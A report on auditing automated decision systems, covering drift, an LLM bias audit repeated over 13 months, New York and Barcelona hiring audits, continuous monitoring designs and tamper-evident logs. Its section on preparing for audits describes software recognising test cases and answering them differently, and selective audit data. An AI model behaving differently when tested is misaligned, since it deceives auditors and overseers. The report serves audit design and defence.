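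AS 2201 does not mention learned models, but its conditions for benchmarking suggest that such models are poor candidates for it. An auditor can read a hand-written rule and see which cases it treats alike, so one case can stand for the rest. The auditor cannot read these groups from a learned model, and two payments that look almost identical to a person may get different answers. Some models' outputs are also partly random, so the same input can produce different results. After retraining, earlier tests no longer establish how the model behaves. If the company freezes a model and runs it without randomness, the same input will produce the same result, but the auditor still needs many test cases to learn how the model behaves.

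Frequent releases weaken the case for fixed rules too. Suppose each new release has a 1% chance of altering a control without anyone noticing. The chance of this happening at least once in three years is 6% with two releases a year and 79% with weekly releases. A company that releases weekly needs tests that run with each release, and its auditor has to examine whether those tests are adequate.

### Testing every decision

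When the records are electronic and the criterion is precise, an auditor may not need to sample, because a program can compare every decision with the company's written rules. If the program reliably identifies wrong decisions, P becomes 1 and the term T(1/P − 1) becomes zero. For quarterly audits with a month for repair, the expected time to correction then falls from 1,530 days to 75.

The PCAOB reports in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) that auditors sometimes analyse whole populations of transactions, mainly to decide where the risks lie. It reports that some also use software to test the details of every item, for example by matching quantities invoiced to quantities shipped. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025.

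Auditors can find small groups, short bursts and duplicate payments by analyzing the whole population, if they write tests for them. But the analysis can also flag more items than people can review. The PCAOB mentions analyses that flag dozens or even hundreds of items. At the payment company, a test that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of correct decisions would produce about 155,000 false alarms a quarter, which would take about 5,200 hours to review at two minutes each. The PCAOB requires auditors to determine whether flagged items indicate misstatements or weak controls, but lets them decide how, and in some cases they may group items with a common cause. Auditors can therefore sample the flagged items, and they are much more likely to find errors there because the test has already removed most of the correct decisions.

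The source of the data matters as much as its completeness. If the payment software converts suppliers' dates incorrectly before storing them, an auditor who tests the stored dates will find no discrepancy, even after testing all 155 million. The PCAOB's amendments address this risk. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must learn where the information came from and how the company processed it. The auditor must also test either whether the company modified the information or the controls over its handling. Here, the auditor needs to compare the stored dates with the suppliers' original files.

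Some firms asked the PCAOB whether testing every item would provide sufficient evidence if the test flagged nothing. The PCAOB declined to set a general rule, but noted that an auditor who had matched all invoices to shipments might still need to examine a sample of customers' purchase orders and cash receipts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards apply in many other countries, is revising its rules on evidence. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed changes to three standards, partly in response to new technology. It aims to issue final versions in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026).

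Testing every decision instead of a sample does not make the test happen sooner. To shorten the wait, the company would have to run the test more often or as each decision is made.

Checking every decision does not make up for checking against a bad criterion. An audit of all of MiDAS's findings against its own rules would not have exposed the flaw in those rules. An auditor could have found it in a handful of files by asking whether anyone had established the claimant's intent.

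## Why audit findings go out of date

An auditor who tests every decision against a sound criterion still learns only how the system behaved during the period under review. Boards and regulators usually want to know how it behaves now. They can rely on an old finding for that only if nothing relevant has changed since, and much can change even while the company's own program stays the same.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or results. The payment company's fault began with drift, when a supplier altered a date format. A new mix of familiar inputs can also raise the error rate. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 0.05% of domestic payments and 1% of foreign ones, and that 5% of payments are foreign. An auditor would correctly report an error rate of just under 0.1%. If the company then wins a large customer abroad and the foreign share grows to 20%, the error rate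 rises to 0.24%, although the software handles each type of payment as it did before.

Audit findings also go out of date when engineers retrain or replace a model, or change the settings and programs around it. Many models only produce a score, and a separate setting, the threshold, determines which scores lead to a refusal. If an employee lowers the threshold from 90 to 80, the system refuses more payments even though the model is the same. Updates to the programs that prepare the model's data can also change the decisions.

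Audit findings also go out of date because people adapt. Thieves who discover that a fraud filter rarely stops payments under $200 will keep each theft below that amount. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gives a subtler example from ride-hailing, where researchers had documented discrimination in how drivers responded to requests. After the platforms changed what information drivers saw in a request, Mejia and Parker (2021) found no discrimination at that stage, but they did find it in cancellations after drivers had accepted. An auditor who only repeated the original test would have wrongly reported that the discrimination had stopped.

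### Changes that the deployer cannot see

A company that runs its own model decides when to change it and can tell its auditor. Many companies instead rent a language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google. Their software sends the provider a request that names the model and receives an answer. The company, as the deployer, is responsible for the decisions it makes with those answers, but the provider controls which model the name refers to.

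Facchini uses "version drift" for cases where the provider keeps the same model but runs it differently, for instance by adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. In "product drift", the provider removes or replaces the model. Providers' own documents record both. Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter and the same weights (the learned numbers inside a model). According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model. On October 8, 2026, Google recorded in its changelog that it was now sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name kept working, so a deployer who missed the changelog could have used the new model without realising it.

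These changes matter to an audit only if they alter the decisions. Facchini cites two earlier comparisons, which had different results. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large changes in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and computer code. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) tested an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and got largely consistent responses. Neither group asked what such changes mean for an audit that someone has already relied on.

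### The same audit a year later

Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, ran the same audit three times over 13 months. In a simulated task, a language model read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed fixed while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Half the profiles listed an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua), and half listed a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model and pitch. The three waves ran on September 14, 2025, September 14, 2026, and October 18 and 19, 2026, and totaled 248,400 calls.

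Only one of the four models in the first wave, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its 2025 identifier a year later. Facchini had requested a dated version, the kind providers offer as fixed, and sent it byte-identical prompts.

The results are given as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). The premium for an elite university fell from d = 0.47 to d = 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. Founders with French names received more than those with White American names in 2025 (d = 0.30), but that advantage had disappeared a year later. Compared with an American university, the penalty for a Chinese university shrank by 60% and the penalty for a British one by 79%.

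The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one observation. If each call counts, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant (p = 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects). But the audit used only 36 names, and a model may react to a particular name instead of the group it is supposed to represent. Facchini therefore also ran a stricter test that counts names instead of calls as observations. In that test, no single effect changed significantly after correction, and the p-value for the elite premium was 0.585. A joint test of all nine effects, also based on names, did find a difference (p = 0.005). GPT-4.1's pattern of bias therefore probably changed during the year, but the joint test doesn't show which effects changed.

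Ordinary variation between runs might also produce such a shift. When Facchini repeated the test on GPT-4.1 five weeks later, the elite premium was d = 0.38 and no effect differed detectably from September. That makes run-to-run variation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because each model had only one repeat, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 moved from d = 0.71 to d = 0.88 over the same five weeks. The cause of the change in GPT-4.1 is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or put a different one behind the name, and Facchini did not record in 2025 which model answered each call.

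The other three models were gone within nine months of the first wave.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Stated minimum notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Shutdown set for January 14, 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down on June 1, 2026 | None | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 (Mistral) | Retired on May 31, 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
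| DeepSeek-V3.1 (run by the hosting firm Together AI) | Removed on May 14, 2026, from the service that Facchini had used | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |

Anthropic, whose model joined in the second wave, promises 60 days' notice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason for shortening the notice here. Providers state all these periods in documentation they can edit at any time. None of the public contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model, although large customers may negotiate better terms. A deployer whose audit findings are supposed to hold for a year therefore can't count on a year's warning before the model is withdrawn, and may get no warning if the provider changes how it runs the model.

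### Which part of the evidence expires

The 2025 audit covered a model that no longer exists, but it was still useful in one respect, since its readers would have been right to expect the replacement to favour elite graduates too. The elite premium was positive in all 16 of Facchini's runs of the original pitch, across models from five providers. In the third wave, six models judged six different pitches, and the premium held in 33 of the 36 combinations after correction. All three exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

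But that reader would have been wrong about how much the model favoured elite founders, and in one case about where to look for the bias. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only about €9,400 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

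Facchini explains this with a theory of "evidence anchoring", based on whether a bias belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. Language models learn from similar data, in which investors have typically rewarded a prestigious degree, so replacing one model with another doesn't remove the preference. But the measured size of the bias applies to one model on one date, and is out of date once the provider changes the model. Facchini therefore suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class. If a company runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers, it controls the changes itself, so the provider's changes can't make its audit out of date, though the model's inputs can still drift.

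The theory needs more testing. Facchini developed it after seeing the first two waves, so those results fit the theory but don't independently confirm it. Before the third wave, Facchini predicted that the elite premium would appear for every model and pitch, but strictly speaking the three exceptions contradict that prediction. All the evidence comes from one simulated task. The study is about how long a measurement lasts. It leaves open whether the models were unfair, because an elite education is not a protected characteristic and a preference for it might be economically justified.

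### Barcelona: a finding that changed without a new model

An audit finding in Barcelona went out of date although nobody had recorded a change to the software. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with vacancies in a semi-automated process. An analyst turns an employer's requirements into filters and keywords, and a commercial platform called TalentClue returns the matching profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist, from which the employer chooses. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

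The gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would have narrowed the gap only to about 3.3 points, so the overall decline explains only part of the change. Auditors often divide the lower rate by the higher one. If there were equal numbers of men and women, that ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An auditor who applied it would have correctly reported a problem in 2017 and none in 2022.

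Galdón-Clavell found no documented retraining and no deliberate attempt to close the gap. More applicants for each vacancy could explain the lower rates, but the data are not enough to tell whether the process began treating women better or the applicants changed. The agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms, and TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates. The data also lacked any information about candidates' qualifications.

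Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a statistically significant difference, but the gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates varied with a job's hours and pay. For full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, they shortlisted 12.12% of women and 11.74% of men. Women were also at a disadvantage in jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, with a ratio of 0.79, but at no significant disadvantage in jobs that paid less.

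A total that combines such different groups can change when the mix of jobs changes. With the rates above, the overall ratio would be 0.98 if 20% of both men's and women's pairings were for full-time jobs, and 0.79 if 90% were, even though the process would be the same in both cases. If an auditor records the rates for each group, others can adjust the finding to a new mix.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to aggregate selection rates, such as those New York City requires, would have cleared the Barcelona process. Whether it would have depends on which stage the auditor examined. The hiring totals were nearly equal, but the shortlisting gap of 2017 was visible without any breakdown by salary or hours. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous evaluation alongside periodic independent audits. She has a commercial interest in both, since she founded and runs Eticas.ai, which sells audits.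 *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software the company built to help employers comply with the New York law.

### New York City: a finding that lasts one year

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, limits how long a bias audit remains valid. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

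The auditor calculates how often the tool advances people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that only score candidates, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*, so a poor result does not by itself require an employer to stop using the tool.

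The one-year period starts on the date of the audit, but the data may be much older. If an auditor finishes on July 1, 2024, using applications from 2023, the employer can rely on the result until the end of June 2025, when even the newest application will be 18 months old. If the next audit uses the same applications, they will be at least 30 months old when that audit expires.

Gerchick and colleagues compared reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that some of the later ones appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without version numbers, they also had difficulty telling whether a changed ratio meant that the tool had changed. Employers or auditors sometimes overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address, which would have made comparison impossible if nobody had saved a copy.

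Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports, from under 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't give a compliance rate, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions.

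By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools or published new reports that the researchers didn't find.

An expiry date also has little effect if nobody enforces it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an account for employers by the law firm DLA Piper. The city department in charge relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. The department had identified one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff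 identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Preparing for a known audit date

A fixed schedule gives a company time to prepare. Much of that preparation is useful, because staff complete missing records and repair faults they had been putting off. But a company can also change its system just for the audit. Suppose the payment company profits from a rule that wrongly refuses refunds, and switches it off for a week around each quarterly audit. An auditor who tests only the running system will never see the rule applied, although it is active on 83 days out of 90.

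A company that can influence which data the auditor uses may get a good result without changing the system. Gerchick and colleagues discuss "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models whose results look good. This is possible under Local Law 144, which lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. The law also allows test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated scores, and others whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores favour no group on average, whatever the tool does with real applicants. These examples show how little an audit can reveal, but they don't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

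A lenient standard can have the same effect. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites a privacy assessment submitted by Google that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against several of the company's services during the assessment period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so it can pass without meeting an external standard.

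Software can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had done this in official emissions tests. Researchers who study audit manipulation often consider an auditor who can only send test cases and read the answers. If the company can identify those cases, it can answer them with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers, and the answers alone won't expose the switch. Flexible models make this manipulation easier, because behaving well on the test cases does little to constrain how they behave on other cases. An auditor can make it harder by disguising test cases as ordinary requests, or by comparing the answers with decisions that real customers received.

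Surprise audits work best against temporary good behaviour. If the payment company's auditor arrived on a random day, there would be an 83 in 90 chance (92%) that the refund rule was switched on. However, picking one random day in each quarter makes the gaps between audits uneven. For a fault that begins at a random time, the expected time until the next audit rises from 45 days to 52.5. At 1,728 wrong decisions a day, the extra 7.5 days add about 13,000 wrong decisions.

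The company would also know, once the auditor had left, that nobody was coming back before the next quarter. To remove that certainty, auditors would have to make a visit equally likely every day. This would make deliberate concealment riskier, but accidental faults would take longer to find on average. Even though a chance of 1 in 90 each day would still mean four visits a year on average, the expected time from a new fault to the next visit would be about 90 days, twice as long as under a regular schedule.

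Unannounced audits help little if the software can recognise test cases or if the company chooses which records to hand over. They are also hard to arrange when the auditor needs the company's staff to grant access to its systems, and hardly possible under rules like New York's, where the employer hires the auditor. Their findings also don't stay true for longer than those of any other audit.

When complete records exist, surprise audits are often unnecessary. If the payment company stores every decision, a sample from the whole quarter will include refunds from the 83 days when the rule applied. The company could then hide the rule only by altering or withholding the records.

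## How evidence is collected from a running system

Ordinary business software keeps the records the business needs, but an auditor usually needs more. The payment company has to know whom it paid, how much and when. It has no commercial reason to keep the supplier's original file, the threshold in force that morning, or the requests it discarded before they reached the model. If nobody collects this evidence while the software runs, auditors may be unable to recover it later. A probe is software that collects it. The probe can run inside the deciding program, around it, or on a separate computer that receives copies of the program's data. Its position determines what data the probe can collect and what happens if the probe fails.

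### Code inside the program, or around it

An embedded audit module is code that an auditor specifies and a programmer places inside an operational system. In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018, first published in 1989), Groomer and Murthy describe modules that continuously capture information relevant to an audit. They built theirs with INGRES, a database program, and gave the auditor an interface for reading the stored information.

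Suppose the payment company's auditor wants to see every payment above $10,000 that lacks a second approval. A programmer adds a few lines of code at the point where the software releases a payment. They check the amount and the approval field, and copy any matching payment to a table reserved for the auditor. Because this code runs inside the program, it can also read values that the program never stores, such as a supplier's date before and after conversion. It could catch the company's date fault if someone had thought to compare the two dates.

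The module's position also causes problems. A slow module delays every payment, and if it crashes, the payment program may crash too. Programmers have to retest it with each release, and they know where it is and what it looks for. An auditor who wants to change the $10,000 limit may have to ask the people being audited to change their own program.

A module that examines one transaction at a time also misses patterns across transactions. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) gives the example of a manager who is allowed to approve purchases of up to $1,000 and repeatedly splits larger ones into parts that each pass the test. To detect this, the auditor needs statistics on everything the manager has approved.

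An interceptor avoids some of these problems by staying outside the program and copying the messages that enter and leave it. *An Analysis of Using State of the Art Technologies to Implement Real-time Continuous Assurance* (Lin, Lin and Liang) compares interceptors with embedded modules on six criteria adapted from an international standard for software quality. Either design should work continuously and automatically, preserve the integrity of the information, be usable, be easy to modify, be easy to move to other systems, and leave the audited system undisturbed. Interceptors did better overall, but neither design met all six criteria.

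Lin and colleagues concluded that the best place for an interceptor is the middleware, the software that carries messages between a company's other systems. Their example is a multinational whose branches bought different systems in different years. A module written for one branch's shipping program would not fit the next branch's, but the messages between branches already pass through shared software. They did not compare efficiency because they considered it a matter of implementation, so a company that decides in milliseconds cannot use their ranking to judge how much delay either design would add.

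At the payment company, an interceptor would record the supplier's original file as it arrived and the refusal as it left, which is enough for an auditor to recalculate the date independently and find the fault. It would not record the model's score or the threshold unless the program sent them out in a message. The company also has to decide whether to hold all payments while a failed interceptor is repaired or let them through unrecorded. If it lets them through, the auditor needs at least a count of the payments that passed during the gap.

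### The Bell Laboratories system

The Continuous Process Auditing System at AT&T Bell Laboratories collected evidence from reports that AT&T's mainframe computers already produced daily for managers. The designers added an instruction to the script that ran each job, so that the mainframe sent a copy of certain reports to an electronic storage bin. According to Vasarhelyi, who led the work, this was the only change to the audited application. Another computer emptied the bin every ten minutes or so and mailed the reports to the auditor's workstation, where small programs picked out the figures the auditor wanted and put them in a database. The auditor saw a flowchart of the billing system with current figures on it, and could open any part for more detail.

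In this system, metrics were figures taken directly from the reports. For a billing system, they might include the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of a serious data error, and the total amount billed. The software compared each metric with a standard and showed an alarm on the screen if the metric exceeded it.

Analytics are relationships that should hold between metrics. Vasarhelyi's billing example is a balance:

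amount billed = amount received − amount rejected ± change in amount held

An auditor can detect missing charges from daily totals, without examining individual bills. The amount billed should equal the amount that arrived, minus the amount rejected, minus any increase in the amount held for later (any decrease is added). Suppose $10 million of charges arrive in a day, the software rejects $200,000 of them for errors, and the total held for later rises from $500,000 to $650,000. The software should then bill 10,000,000 − 200,000 − 150,000 = $9,650,000. If the billing report shows $9,610,000, charges worth $40,000 have disappeared between arrival and billing.

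Other analytics are looser. The number of bills expected on a given day depends on the season and the day of the week, so someone has to decide how far the actual number may stray before it matters. Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm, which differ mainly in who receives them:

1. Minor alarms concern the auditing system itself, for instance when a report fails to arrive.
2. Low-level operational alarms go to the managers who run the audited system.
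3. Higher-level alarms go to the auditor and trigger an "exception audit" of whatever caused them.
4. High-level alarms warn both the auditors and top management of a serious crisis.

The lowest level is easy to undervalue. A separate layer that has stopped receiving data shows no exceptions, which on a screen can look the same as a system without faults. Knight Capital had not assigned anyone to receive alarms such as its 97 e-mails about Power Peg, and nobody acted on them.

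Vasarhelyi acknowledges several difficulties in designing the system. Most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set alarm thresholds. Knowledge of how the audited system worked was scattered among manuals, charts, managers and auditors, and some of it existed only in the software. The team also did very little to validate the rules before building them into the system. Novice auditors tended to look at a snapshot of the figures, as in an ordinary audit based on a few days of data, but began asking for more analytics once they had seen the trends.

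He used "continuously" to mean daily. Tests that auditors would normally perform once a year ran every day, which reduces T in the earlier formula from 365 to 1. Daily tests would still have been too slow to catch Knight's 45-minute failure.

A balance can also miss wrong automated decisions. At the payment company, requests received should equal payments approved, plus requests refused, plus or minus the change in requests held. When the software misreads a date and refuses a valid payment, the request moves from "approved" to "refused", and the totals still balance. If the company normally refuses 2% of requests, or 34,560 a day, the fault raises that number by at most 1,728, or 5%. An analytic on the refusal rate might detect the increase, but ordinary daily variation could easily hide it.

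### Whether anyone used it

The sources disagree about whether CPAS was implemented. A Bell Laboratories abstract, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), mentions an implementation in large database systems. Vasarhelyi wrote in 1996 that the system "allowed for continuous process audit" of AT&T's financial systems. But the article in CFO, for which he was interviewed six years later, states that the company tested CPAS for four years and never implemented it, partly because other departments opposed it.

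These accounts are consistent if "implementation" in 1989 meant a working program. The 1996 paper also calls CPAS a prototype and reports tests on two very large financial systems, one of which was still changing rapidly. None of the three accounts describes auditors routinely relying on it. CPAS most likely ran on real company data but remained a trial, so it is evidence that the design was feasible but provides little evidence of whether it improved audits.

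*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018) describes a later pilot at Siemens that, like the prototype, used a separate auditing layer. This layer was fully independent and could read from the company's business software but not write to it. Read-only access greatly reduces the danger that a faulty probe will damage the system under audit, but the layer still depends on the data that system supplies, including any dates it has converted wrongly.

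### Following a balance from step to step

One balance covers one step, but real transactions pass through many steps, and the unit of measurement often changes along the way. Vasarhelyi illustrates this with an invented system for billing long-distance telephone calls. The billing company receives tapes of call records from other telephone companies, reads them into datasets, splits those into individual calls, assigns the calls to accounts, prices them, applies discounts and prints the bills. An auditor would count tapes first, then datasets, calls and minutes, then dollars, and finally bills.

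Continuity equations link these counts. For each step the auditor estimates a transition ratio, which converts the unit before the step into the unit after it. In the example, 2.3 tapes make one dataset on average, and a dataset holds 130,000 calls, so one tape should yield 130,000 / 2.3, or about 56,500 calls. At an average price of $0.71 those calls are worth $40,130. If 47% of that value qualifies for a 25% discount, the company should bill

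$40,130 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,415

for each tape. A day on which 100 tapes arrive should therefore produce bills of about $3.5 million. If it produces $2 million, the auditor can compare the intermediate counts and find the step at which the calls or dollars went missing.

The weakness is that the ratios vary so much. A ratio that Vasarhelyi treats as relatively stable moves between 1.8 and 2.8, more than 20% either side of 2.3, so an auditor would miss a fault that lost one call in a thousand. Ratios also change when nothing is wrong. In his example, independent telephone companies send 0.7 tapes per dataset and the Bell companies send 2.7. If the independents' share of datasets rose from 20% to 40%, the overall ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.9 with nothing lost. To avoid a false alarm, an auditor would need a separate ratio for each type of supplier.

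AT&T later tried a more thorough method on its actual billing systems by following every call. Hume explains in *Auditing a large legacy billing system* that auditors of telephone billing normally analyse statistical summaries of each system and sometimes trace a very small set of calls. The system that Hume, Daniels and MacLellan (2000) describe in *Gecko* instead checked whether the company billed every call exactly once.

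Gecko tapped the data flowing within and between seven major billing systems, which involved a few hundred processing steps. For each record it found, it made a 96-byte tag that identified the call and the stage it had reached, then grouped the tags by call. A call with tags from the early stages but none from billing was delayed or lost. Staff could look up the individual calls behind any number in a report. By 2000, Gecko was adding about 1.2 billion tags a day and storing some 60 billion. The daily reports were ready an average of 7.6 hours after the update began.

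Much of the effort went into getting the data out. The extra traffic would have been close to 15% of the total on AT&T's network, so the team put small computers next to the billing systems to compress the data before sending it. Because record formats changed fairly often, the team wrote software that generated new parsers from the format descriptions. To detect lost files, the sending computer transmitted each file's length and a checksum (a number calculated from the contents), and later sent a list of all the files it had transmitted. The receiving computer requested any file on the list that it didn't have.

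Collecting evidence would be far easier for the payment company. If each of its 1,728,000 daily decisions left five 96-byte tags, the tags would total about 830 megabytes a day, and there would be less than a hundredth as many as Gecko handled. Gecko was continuous monitoring, as this report uses the term, because AT&T's consumer billing division built it to watch its own work. An independent auditor could have used the output, but would first have had to check that the taps captured everything.

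### What the record of a model's decision must hold

Tags show that a decision happened, but to judge whether it was right, an auditor needs an audit trail, a stored record that lets someone reconstruct the decision later. A model's decision depends on more things than a bookkeeping entry does, and several of them can change overnight.

| What to record | What the auditor can't establish without it |
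|---|---|
| The input as received, and as the model got it | Whether other software altered a date on the way |
| The output, including any score | Whether a refusal was a close call |
| The version of the model and of the prompt | Whether last quarter's audit covers this decision |
| The threshold and other settings | Whether the score or a changed setting led to the refusal |
| The time of each step | Which decisions belong to a short burst of errors |
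| Any human override, with the original output | Whether a person or the software decided |
| The cases filtered out before the model | Whether the system lost or turned away a whole group |

The prompt is the set of instructions that a deployer sends to a language model with each case. An employee can rewrite it in a minute, and this may affect decisions as much as switching to a new model. A deployer that rents its model can't rely on the model name in its own requests to identify the version that answered, so it should store whatever identifier the provider returns with each answer. Even this won't reveal a change if the provider keeps the same identifier.

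Some deployers plan to save space by storing only the input and running the model again if anyone asks for the output. This works for a fixed program with fixed settings. It fails if the provider has withdrawn the model. It also fails if the model's output is partly random, because the second output may differ from the one that took effect. Storing the output takes little space. At an assumed two kilobytes per decision, the payment company would need about 3.5 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 terabytes a year.

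The audit trail should include overrides. In Michigan, the agency itself gave conflicting figures for how many of its fraud findings were automatic. A field recording who or what made each finding would have shown the correct number. If an employee can change the model's answer, the record should also keep the original answer. Otherwise, the employee's corrections make the model look better than it is.

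The cases that never reached the model are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the payment company uses a filter to reject badly formatted requests before they reach its model. An audit of the model's decisions would find nothing wrong even if the filter rejected every request from one supplier. In Barcelona, the agency did not keep the analysts' search terms, so the auditor could see who had made the shortlist but not which filters had removed the others.

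### What developers actually log

In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of such records in public software. They chose 20 code libraries that help developers measure or improve a model's fairness, privacy, security or explainability, then found 85 projects on GitHub that used at least one of them. These projects called the libraries in 5,733 places. Privacy accounted for 5,120 of the calls (89.3%) and fairness for 118 (2.1%).

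The researchers also read a random sample of 382 discussions from almost 45,000 in a larger set of machine-learning projects. Only 31 dealt with any of these subjects. The researchers found that developers logged model accuracy but not the measures an auditor of fairness or privacy would want. The missing information included differences in results between groups, the settings that determine how much a model may reveal about any one person in its data, and SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

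The gap is probably real, since the researchers picked projects whose developers had already shown some interest in these subjects. The proportions are less informative because one call can run once or a million times, and a single large project can contain thousands of calls. The 89.3% figure therefore doesn't mean developers spend nine tenths of their effort on privacy. Public code may also differ from the private systems of banks and insurers. Foalem and colleagues drew up a list of what developers should log and asked practitioners to assess it, but only 22 of the 2,735 people they e-mailed replied, and 13 of those were researchers.

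Their list consists largely of summary measures, from which an auditor can't recover the individual decisions. If the payment company logs only that the ratio between men's and women's refusal rates was 0.95 in March, nobody can later work out the ratio for small payments or for one district. If it also logs each decision and the relevant facts about the applicant, an auditor can calculate those ratios, as well as measures that no one had thought of in March.

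### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or deciding on public benefits, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

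The article sets minimum log fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. They need not include input data from searches that found no match, so an auditor relying on the minimum could investigate false matches but not missed ones.

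Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is enough for a quarterly audit, but if a company keeps only the minimum, an annual auditor could find that the logs from the first half of the year are gone. Some reviews happen even later. In 2017, Michigan's agency was still reviewing findings from 2013.

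These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

These requirements might not apply to some systems in this report's examples. The Act excludes the detection of financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, and software that approves payments between companies would probably not be on the high-risk list either. MiDAS decided on public benefits, which are on the list, but it applied rules that people had written. According to the Act's introductory text, its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out such rules.

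### Records that nobody can change unnoticed

Even a complete audit trail is stored on the company's own computers. If the company switched off its illegal refund rule before the auditor came, it might also edit the audit trail. Cryptography can expose such edits, though it can't prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash function, written H, which turns any record into a short string of fixed length. The same record always gives the same string, a change to one character gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to find two records that share a string under a sound modern function. In a hash chain, the software combines each record with the hash before it:

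h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Each hash depends on every earlier record. If an employee alters record 500,000 of the day's 1,728,000, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of the 1,228,000 records after it.

That alone would not stop the employee, because an ordinary computer can recalculate all those hashes within seconds. Someone outside the company has to hold a copy of the final hash. If the company sends it to the auditor at midnight, any later change to the day's records produces a final hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy. Changes made before midnight go unnoticed. If the company sends a hash every minute, only about 1,200 records can be altered unnoticed at any time.

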